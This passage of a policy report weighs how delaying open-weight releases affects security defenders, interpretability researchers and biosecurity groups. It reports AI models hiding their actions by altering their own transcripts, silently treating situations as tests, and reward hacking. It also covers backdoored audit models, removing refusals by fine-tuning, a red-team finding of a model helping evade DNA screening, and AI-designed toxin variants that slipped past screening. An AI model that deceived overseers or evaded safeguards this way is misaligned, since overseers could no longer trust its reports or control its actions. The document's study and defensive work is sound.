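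Amazon ran most of these tests itself and had a new product to promote. Ergo's clearest wins over Kimi K3.1 Pro are on Amazon's three private tests, which nobody else can repeat. Amazon doesn't seem to have treated its rivals unfairly on the public tests. It gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 63.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, close to the 65.7 that 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The order is also the same on the Agent Arena Index, which Amazon doesn't control. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo was the best American open-weight model on that index but only fourth among all open-weight models, four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small.

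Nemotron 3 Ultra's scores in Amazon's table look suspicious. It was the best American open-weight model in June, but it scored zero on several tests and 3.7 on DeepSWE, where every other model scored at least 42. The tests may be too hard for it, or the software around the model may have caused the low scores. Japan's AI Safety Institute also got a score near zero for GLM-5.3 until it changed the software around that model.

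The larger weakness is that the 12 tests cover programming, science and office tasks, but not security work. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, so a permitted model that matches it at programming could still be well behind at hacking, and the extra lag for security teams may be longer than three months. Mistral's Large 4 might be an exception. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral promotes it for cyber defense and aims it at businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. Downing reports that Large 4's best result came on a cyber test.

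Rules about a model's country of origin can also make the hardware more expensive. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, and *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) lists Large 4 at about 1.05 trillion, compared with 320 billion for GLM-5.3. At half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 would need 160 gigabytes, and each of the other two would need more than 500. A defender barred from Chinese weights would therefore need over three times as much memory to run Ergo or Large 4 as an attacker needs for GLM-5.3. Amazon has also optimized Ergo for its own chips, and according to the TechCrunch report that Slashdot quotes, it was unclear how easily other companies could run it at first.

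### Whose weights the delay affects

For a defender who has to avoid Chinese models, the effect of a delay depends on which lab is withholding.

When Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August, attackers who wanted the model had to wait, but a defense agency that couldn't use it lost nothing. In that case, the objection that delay slows defenders as much as attackers is wrong.

If Amazon had held back Ergo instead, attackers could have kept using Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is better on most of the public tests. The agency would have had to use Inkling 2 Small or Mistral Large 4. The agency's best available score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would have dropped from 46.2 to 30.1, while the attackers' would have stayed at 63.3. Even on Amazon's own AI SWE test, where Ergo beats every other open-weight model, the attackers' best available score would have dropped by about 7 points and the agency's by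 about 14. The objection is too mild here, because the delay would hurt the defender more than the attacker.

A government can make American labs hold back their weights much more easily than it can make Chinese labs do so. If it did this while barring its own agencies and contractors from using Chinese models, it would delay the only open weights those defenders may use, and attackers would still have the better Chinese ones. An agency that runs Gemini on its own isolated servers could tolerate the delay, but a small defense contractor without such an installation would fall further behind attackers with each Chinese release.

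## Interpretability and alignment researchers outside the labs

Interpretability researchers study how a model works rather than just using it for a job, as hospitals and defense contractors do. They need to read and change the numbers inside the model, so they depend on open weights more than most security teams do, although they don't always need newly released ones.

### Research that needs a model's internals

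Much safety research needs only a model's outputs. Researchers can measure how often a model deceives people, or how easily a cleverly worded prompt gets around its safeguards, by sending requests and reading the replies. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examined 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, all of which involved prompting the model. Closed models are often better subjects for such work because they are more capable, so delaying open weights slows these researchers only a little.

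Delay can still hinder researchers outside the labs, because a provider may retire the version they tested, and then nobody can repeat the work. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that many conclusions from experiments on language models rest on information currently available only for open-weight models.

Other research needs white-box access. A model's activations form a long list of numbers at each of its layers for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations and predicts something about the model's behavior. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task through a shortcut its developer didn't want. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026),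 the company first used simple code examples to find a direction, d, in the activations:

d = average activation with cheating − average activation without cheating

The further a new activation lies along the direction d, the stronger the sign of cheating. The probes caught cases of cheating that another AI model missed when it read the first model's written reasoning.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation, x, as a sum of learned directions:

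x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Most of the f values are zero for any one token, and researchers hope that each direction represents one recognizable concept. Training the network requires a huge number of recorded activations.

Reading a model's activations shows only which ones accompany a behavior. To find the cause, researchers switch off part of the model or add a vector to its activations, then see how the output changes. They also compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an internal number changed slightly. Gradients help them trace an answer to the parts of the model that produced it and search efficiently for inputs that defeat its safeguards.

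Some researchers fine-tune a model to have a known flaw and then test whether an auditor can find it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studied such models, including some with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. Comparing each neuron in a flawed model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find the hidden behavior.

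They also examined models that had been through "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which a developer needs to know before relying on unlearning to make weights safe to release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for open-weight models that better resist harmful fine-tuning, and researchers can test that resistance only by trying to fine-tune the models. So a delay holds up some research that would make later open releases safer.

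Miller and colleagues found 258 papers that needed weights. About 67% fine-tuned a model and 27% examined its internals. Most of these could not have used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the main closed alternative the researchers considered. The service accepted only 512 megabytes of training data and reported a few measures of progress, but did not show what was changing inside the model.

Nobody seems to have counted how many safety papers use open weights. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* identified 2,328 safety papers at three leading conferences between 2019 and 2026. Interpretability was the largest area, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Together they make up 48% of the total, and most work in both areas requires weights. That figure is only a rough guide to how much safety research depends on open weights, because some of those papers come from labs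 that can study their own models, and some papers in other areas need weights too.

The closest direct measurement covers scientific research in general. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found that 44.0% of 2026 papers using a single model family used an open-weight one. Recent growth in open-weight use came from Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, while use of Llama and Mistral fell. If Alibaba stopped releasing Qwen's weights, it would probably delay more outside research than if Meta withheld a new Llama.

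### A neuron study, step by step

A neuron is one of the small computing units in a model. Many researchers had given up on studying neurons one by one because a neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In 2023, an OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of them.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that most neurons are understandable. Preliminary audits of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of its neurons have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata acknowledges that the exact figure depends on what counts as one job.

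The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The table shows which of the steps a researcher could do if Alibaba offered the model only through ordinary hosted access.

| Step | Result | With hosted access only |
|---|---|---|
| Record how strongly each neuron responds to a large amount of text | Data for the later steps | Blocked |
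| Set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in the specialist blocks the model selects for each token | The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9% | Blocked |
| Trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output | Most neurons had a single function, or one that mattered far more than the rest | Blocked |
| Have AI agents describe each neuron in plain language | Short descriptions | Agents could write them, but without data from the blocked steps |
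| Have another model use a description to predict whether the neuron will respond to a passage | 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text | Prediction possible, checking blocked |
| Switch the neuron off and put simulated activations in its place | Repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired | Blocked |
| Write new text that should make the neuron respond | Stronger responses than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text | Writing possible, measuring blocked |

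Researchers cannot make any of the study's measurements through hosted access, but they could still use a strong closed model as an assistant. Shone and Dunlap, for example, used a Claude agent to help choose neurons in open-weight models. A better hosted model can therefore speed up interpretability research even while its weights stay private.

### From outputs to full weights

Several levels of access lie between a chat window and a downloadable file. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposes giving outside researchers the minimum access their work requires, so that they can study powerful models without spreading them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the levels and the techniques each one allows.

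| Level | What the researcher gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs only | Test questions, attempts to break safeguards by prompting |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Freedom to run any experiment on the model, but not to copy its weights | Gradients, interpretability, fine-tuning |
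| White-box | The weights themselves | All of the above, plus copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal test results | Tracing a problem to how the developer built the model |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels, and a researcher may have it with or without access to the internals.

By this classification, the whole neuron study could have been done with de facto white-box access. Interpretability researchers use open weights because labs don't generally offer outsiders that level of access. Miller and colleagues attribute the labs' restrictions to worries about intellectual property, competition and revenue. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points out that, as a result, researchers often can't apply their methods to the most powerful models, even though concern about powerful models is why they develop them.

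Some safety research also needs the training data, which developers of open-weight models usually keep private. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, publishes its models' weights along with the data and code it uses in the later stages of training. In September 2026 it described how Goodfire had used that data and code to trace unwanted behavior to individual training examples, which would not have been possible with the weights alone.

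### Other ways to study a model's internals

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that lets researchers study large open-weight models without owning the hardware. Researchers use the NNsight software to specify which of a model's internal values to read or change. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) then runs the experiment on shared GPUs and returns the results.

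NDIF can't run a model until it has the weights, so a delay affects its users as much as anyone else. After a release, though, NDIF can shorten their wait for hardware. It also shows that research on a model's internals can technically be done remotely, so a closed lab could offer something similar for its own models. The lab would have to restrict what it returned, because detailed internal data could help a competitor copy the model.

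Some labs release tools instead. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, first released in 2024, is a free collection of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma models, so outsiders don't have to train their own. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced an Anthropic tool that describes activations in ordinary English. One copy of a model turns an activation into text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Anthropic published the code, along with trained versions for popular open models.

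Someone has to train new versions of these tools for each model, so most outsiders couldn't start serious work on the first day even with an immediate release.

A few outsiders can work with a lab directly. Shone and Dunlap did their research through the Anthropic Fellows Program, but on open-weight models. Perhaps fellows can't easily study Claude's internals, or the two researchers wanted others to be able to repeat the work. Such programs also reach a minority of the field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* detected links to the safety organizations, programs and funders on its list in only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text it could check.

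OpenAI offers much deeper access to Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, the four organizations named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they can receive source code, training data and copies of models saved during training, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire will analyze model internals, and Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review the company's alignment tests.

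This is more than open weights would provide, since it includes unreleased models and records of how OpenAI trained them. But OpenAI decides who takes part and what they may see. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but it can't do so just because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

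Some government institutes test closed models before release. That access probably has limits too, since AISI's Model Transparency team needs open weights for some of its work. Under the European Union's code of practice, AI developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define what that means in practice.

### Whether findings carry over to stronger models

If findings from older or smaller models also apply to the strongest ones, outsiders lose little by waiting for new weights. *Position* (2025), which calls for labs to release small "analog" versions of their closed models, argues that much alignment research carries over from small models to large ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes it as uncertain whether interpretability techniques carry over, partly because large models can have abilities that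 small ones lack.

Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, which is about 90 times the size of Qwen3-32B. This is encouraging, but Cammarata works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, and the detailed evidence for the largest models is still to come.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gave a more mixed answer. It measured how many neurons were needed in each of 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The researchers kept only the most active neurons for each token and allowed the prediction error to rise by 2.9%, the same as in Tigges and colleagues' experiment. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The share also fell with size in the other three families of the same basic design. But the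 largest Gemma model needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Someone who had studied only small models could have predicted the falling share and still badly underestimated how much there would be to understand in a large one.

Findings can fail to carry over even between small models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether researchers could move internal states between models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The transfer failed in both pairs where a Mistral model received the states. A synonym check, meant to show that the models shared meanings and not just word associations, held up well in only one of four models. The researchers had no access to the internals of leading closed models and leave open whether their results apply to those models.

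Methods seem to carry over to new models better than specific findings do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool on three closed Claude models of different ages and sizes, and in all three its descriptions became more informative as training went on. Versions of the tool also exist for open models. So an outsider can probably develop a useful method on an old model, but someone still has to run it on the new model to learn about that model.

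Some behavior appears first in closed models. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic found cases where the model's activations suggested that it was treating a situation as a test, although it had not said so. Outsiders couldn't check this. But by September, Goodfire had reported that leading open models also recognized when they were being evaluated, so outsiders could study a similar behavior about seven months after Opus 4.6 came out.

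Outside researchers may have to wait longer to study what happened in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Goodfire, the OpenAI models involved tried to alter their own transcripts to hide what they had done, and newer models appear better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Outsiders can look for early signs of this in open models, but an older model may not show it at all if the behavior depends on abilities that only the strongest models have.

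### What a delay of some months costs

Recent studies suggest that the release date often isn't what holds outside researchers back.

| Study | Published | Open models used |
|---|---|---|
| *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* | August 2026 | Models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters |
| Goodfire | September 2026 | Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, Qwen 3.8 Max |
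| Cammarata | October 2026 | Mainly Qwen3-32B, with some work on larger models |
| Tigges and colleagues | November 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| inneratom-ai | November 2026 | 23 models with up to 35 billion parameters |

Cammarata's 90% figure comes from a model that Alibaba released in April 2025, about 18 months before the essay. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap illustrate their argument with a neuron from Llama 3.1 8B, which was then more than two years old. Most of these studies used models with 35 billion parameters or fewer, although Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, had been available since July. Researchers choose small models because they are cheap to run and good tools exist for them. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had already found a growing gap in research on the internals of the largest models. Waiting an extra month for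 another huge model would not have affected most of this work.

Goodfire's study is the exception. It came out on September 17, 52 days after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. If Moonshot had waited another two months, Goodfire would have had to leave that model out or publish later. Its main conclusion would probably have been the same even without Kimi K3, because Goodfire would still have had GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, and it found reward hacking in at least half of the runs for every model it tested.

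How much a delay slows researchers therefore depends on what they study. Someone studying how neurons work in general loses very little. Someone studying a behavior that no existing open model shows has to wait out the full delay, unless a lab gives them access sooner, as in the invented example of the interpretability lab. Someone who wants to audit Claude itself gains nothing from another developer's release, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights and opening another company's model doesn't reveal what is inside Claude. Hackers don't have this problem, because they can switch to another model with the same skills.

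Withholding weights doesn't slow researchers inside the labs, who can study a model's internals before the public has heard of it. *Model access for third-parties* calls the difference between what employees and outsiders can use the "model access gap" and warns that it may grow. During a delay, only a lab's own staff and the few outsiders it invites can check its claims about its newest models, and a longer delay extends that period. Losing independent checks is probably worse than having a few papers come out late, because lab teams may do excellent research but work for a company with a product to sell.

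Attackers lose little when interpretability research slows down, because they only need a model to work and don't have to understand why it does. Some of the same techniques are useful to them, such as using gradients to find inputs that defeat safeguards, and these inputs sometimes work on closed models too. But anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals by ordinary fine-tuning, without studying its neurons.

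If a delay prevents attacks, it does so by keeping the model's capabilities from attackers, and the months researchers lose don't add to that protection. A developer could reduce this loss by sharing the weights with vetted researchers during the delay.

Researchers outside the labs probably lost very little when Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, because they already had GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and had barely begun to study the larger of the two. They would lose much more if all the leading open-weight developers stopped releasing new models for a year. They could still learn plenty from Kimi K3, but they could not test whether any of it applied to the models people were using by then.

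## Biosecurity groups and biological models

Biosecurity groups work to prevent or limit outbreaks, including deliberate ones. A few need a model's weights as much as interpretability researchers do, but many of the groups' defenses involve no AI model. How much a delay slows them depends on their work and on which of two kinds of model the delay affects.

### Language models and biological design tools

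The Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* names general language models and biological design tools as two of the more important kinds of AI in this field. A language model such as GPT-6.2 Astra can explain a lab technique or suggest why an experiment failed. A biological design tool learns from biological data instead of ordinary text, and predicts or designs biological material. Evo 2 works with genomes, ESM3 designs proteins, and AlphaFold 3 predicts the shape a protein folds into.

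Many design tools have no closed-only window because their developers publish the weights. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes this as typical and adds that these models are smaller than the leading language models, which makes them easier to train, share and modify. Some companies restrict access to their weights. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) explains that Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3 but gives the weights only to academic and other noncommercial users. The developer of ESM3 hosts the full model and openly releases a smaller version for academic research.

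The lag between closed and open-weight language models in biology has sometimes been very short. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so withholding gpt-oss would have kept little of that knowledge from attackers. OpenAI's own report nevertheless concluded that the release could still add to the risk.

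The window may be longer for specialized language models. In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model available only to "qualified customers". Ostrovsky (2026) reported in *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* that the model significantly outperformed OpenAI's public models in biology and chemistry.

### What each defense needs

Someone who wants to turn a digital design into a virus or a toxin usually has to order DNA. The Institute for Progress' *How to secure the DNA supply chain* calls synthetic DNA the highest-leverage chokepoint on the way to a biological threat. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, DNA companies use software to compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. They also review close matches and check who the customer is and what the DNA is for. This screening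 doesn't require an AI model, so delaying a model's release doesn't affect it.

Screening software compares sequences with known dangerous ones, so it can miss a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble them. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes predicting what a sequence does instead, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. According to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, fixing the problem will probably require the same AI technology that threatens to undermine screening. This is the symmetric-lag objection applied to biology. It is a good argument for giving new design tools to screening companies early, but a weaker one for giving them to everyone, because few organizations write screening software.

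Design tools also help with detection and treatment. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes designed proteins that make a pathogen easier to detect by capturing it from a sample, and others that bind to influenza or SARS-CoV-2 and might become treatments. Researchers can do much of this design work on hosted tools. Carter and Butchello point out that some hosted tools let users fine-tune on their own data, and that hosting can reach more people than open weights do. They acknowledge that scientists often need the weights to check and repeat each other's work or to develop a model further.

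| Defensive work | What it mainly uses | Need for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checking DNA orders against known threats | Databases and matching software | None |
| Testing that software with altered sequences | Protein design tools | High, unless a provider grants special hosted access |
| Predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does | Protein models, still in development | Probably high, because customers' orders are confidential |
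| Detecting outbreaks | Samples, lab tests and some AI analysis | Low |
| Designing vaccines and treatments | Protein design and structure prediction | Low for a single design, higher for retraining or repeating a study |
| Testing a language model's biological safeguards | The language model itself | Low, if the developer lets testers in |

The last row describes work that biosecurity groups already do. OpenAI gave the group SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks before its release, including a version with no biological safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that one early version, with its outside filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in a backup layer. SecureBio was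 still able to find it without OpenAI publishing any weights.

### The Paraphrase Project

In one case, defenders used open design tools to find and fix a weakness in DNA screening. In late 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft asked whether such tools could disguise a dangerous protein by changing its sequence while keeping its shape. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that they generated thousands of variants of the toxin ricin on a computer, and that the variants got through when they worked with two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to test the screening.

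The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, appeared in Science in October 2025. The team generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran them through screening tools from four providers. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. After the providers patched their software, the tools missed about 3% of the variants.

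The team never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. A later lab study with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the patched software and still keep the protein working. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins.

In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordering an altered sequence in short pieces would defeat the patches. They cut 5,505 altered sequences into about 700,000 fragments. Two of the four tools worked well on pieces as short as 50 letters of DNA, and the providers of the other two improved their results by using different versions. But sequence-based screening would fail if future design tools could make working proteins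 that barely resemble natural ones, and no tool that predicts function is ready to replace it. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* also predicts that screening will gradually lose its value, after holding off most would-be attackers for perhaps many years.

Microsoft and its partners kept the weakness secret until the patches were widely used. They also withheld the riskiest data and code from the published paper. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that researchers can request this material from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and an expert committee decides. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard and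 can declassify it when the risk has passed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the program running.

The project supports part of the objection, because the defenders needed the same tools an attacker would use and had to run them tens of thousands of times on harmful proteins. A hosted service with ordinary safeguards would probably have blocked that. However, the fix didn't depend on public release. The work took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, and meanwhile anyone else with the same idea could have exploited the weakness. If the tools' developers had given them to screening companies ten months before the public, the patch could have been ready on release day.

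That assumes someone in the early group would have thought of the problem. Nobody had assigned it to Horvitz and Wittmann, who noticed it because they followed the field and could use the tools freely. A small early-access program might have left them out.

A patch also helps only where DNA companies use it. The Institute for Progress estimates that about 80% of commercial providers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. The United States does not require screening, and GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* urges Congress to require it. Such a law would probably do more for defense than releasing a design tool a few months earlier or later.

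### Leaving out pathogen data

Developers can also try to keep the dangerous skill out of the weights they publish by excluding pathogen data from training. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. ESM3 performed noticeably worse on tests about viruses when its developers excluded viral proteins. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the model did poorly on tests about viruses that infect humans. AISI likewise found that filtering the training data of protein models was effective and selective.

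The effect of filtering doesn't reliably survive fine-tuning. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had excluded, and it became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that users did the same with the first Evo model, and that only a handful of design tools have any safeguard like this. These results show that fine-tuning restores some ability, though it may be less than if the model had been trained on the data from the start. AISI says that undoing a strict filter often takes much more computing than removing safeguards added after training. Filtering therefore probably stops someone who lacks the data or the skill to retrain a model, but only slows a capable laboratory.

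Filtering also affects defenders, because a vaccine researcher may need the ability that the developer removed. A filtered model released today could be less useful to that researcher than an unfiltered one released next year. Filtering would presumably not affect a chemist designing enzymes for laundry detergent.

Bloomfield and colleagues, including researchers at RAND and Johns Hopkins, propose restricting the most dangerous biological data instead of the models. Their plan has five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The highest covers data on what makes potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity. Approved scientists could use the most sensitive data inside secure computing centers but could not take out the weights of a model trained on it. During a major outbreak, governments would lift the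 restrictions on data about that pathogen. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that these controls would make open releases safer, since attackers would lack the data to retrain a model that had been trained without it. But the plan covers only newly created data, so sequences that are already public will stay public.

### What language models added for novices

The best evidence on how much language models help people in a real laboratory comes from a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no lab experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Without being taught how, both groups attempted tasks that together resemble building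 a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy.

| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with language models got further through the work, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

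So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. However, the researchers had the models' safety classifiers switched off, so participants met fewer obstacles than ordinary customers do and in that respect were more like people running open weights.

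If the estimate is right, withholding a model in mid-2025 would have denied a novice only modest help with lab work. Models helped novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. Knowing the right answer evidently doesn't give a novice the practical skill to carry it out in a lab.

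The trial is weaker evidence about today's models. By June 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, which CAISI found about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model released months after the trial ended. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, although CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. The trial also didn't cover trained biologists, who can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state program develop weapons of mass destruction.

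### Why biology differs from software

A software company can sometimes write a fix and send it to millions of machines within days, but a vaccine takes much longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorization, which was exceptionally fast. Moderna settled on the sequence for its vaccine within days, then spent most of the year on testing and manufacturing. A better design tool could have saved very little of that time, so getting such a tool late might not have delayed the vaccine much.

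Most of the other defenses don't depend on having the attacker's model. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) divides biodefense into prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. Working hospitals and stocks of protective equipment help against an engineered virus, whichever model its maker used, and against a natural one. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts converged on similar layers of defense, including preparation that limits the damage when prevention fails.

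In biology, a short closed-only window mainly helps defensive projects that are already under way. It does little for projects that start when the window opens, because nobody can develop a vaccine in six months against a threat they haven't seen. Suppose a government needs 24 months to install better air filters in its hospitals, and an open-weight model with a dangerous new skill would appear in month 20. A four-month delay lets the government finish first. If the model would appear in month 6, the same delay helps less, but it still cuts the hospitals' exposure from 18 months to 14. The Paraphrase Project also shows that one important biological defense is software, and that ten months was enough to fix it.

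The opposite conclusion is that any delay is worth having, because a pandemic would be so terrible. This also goes too far, because the model may help to save lives as well. Imagine that releasing a model adds a chance of 1 in 100,000 each month that someone causes a pandemic that kills 10 million people. On average, each month of delay then prevents

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 deaths

If the same one-month delay holds up treatments that would have saved 150 people, it causes more deaths than it prevents. If every drug researcher who needs the model can use a hosted version, the delay may cause almost no deaths. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The estimate should also count only the risk the model adds beyond that of rivals' open models.

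In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold improvement for novices using language models. The 2025 trial's plausible range ended well below that. These forecasts are judgments rather than measurements, and forecasters had expected more than twice as many people to complete the core tasks with language models as without them. Still, they suggest that a delay is much more useful for a model that helps a lot in the laboratory than for one that only scores well on tests.

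### What biosecurity bodies want

The biosecurity groups that have published proposals mostly favor managed access, in which developers check who users are before giving them access to a risky tool. The most comprehensive plan is Carter and Butchello's, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit. It has four risk levels and sets lighter requirements for people who use a hosted tool than for people who want the complete model.

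| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the complete model | Who may use it hosted |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | The same users, if they have a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same users, if a specific project requires it | The same users, if they have a reason |

Carter and Butchello would publish weights without restriction only at the lowest level, because a developer can't take back published weights. At level 2, a user might need only a working email address and an institution with a plausible interest. At level 4, the developer would also check project plans and funding. Their example of a level 2 tool is a model, trained on many kinds of protein or genome sequences, whose designs nobody has tested in a laboratory. Many such models are already free to download, so the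 plan would restrict future releases more than existing ones.

Other groups are also moving toward managed access. NTI plans to build a platform to demonstrate it, and CEPI, which funds vaccine development, intends to use tiered access for the data and AI tools on its pandemic-preparedness platform. IBBIS already uses tiered access for the Paraphrase data.

Managed access could work better in biology than in cybersecurity. Most professional protein designers belong to a university, company or public laboratory that can vouch for them, while a volunteer who maintains important software may have no employer involved. With managed access, the delay would no longer be the same for defenders and attackers. A virologist could get the weights soon after applying, while someone no institution will vouch for would have to wait for an open release or find another tool.

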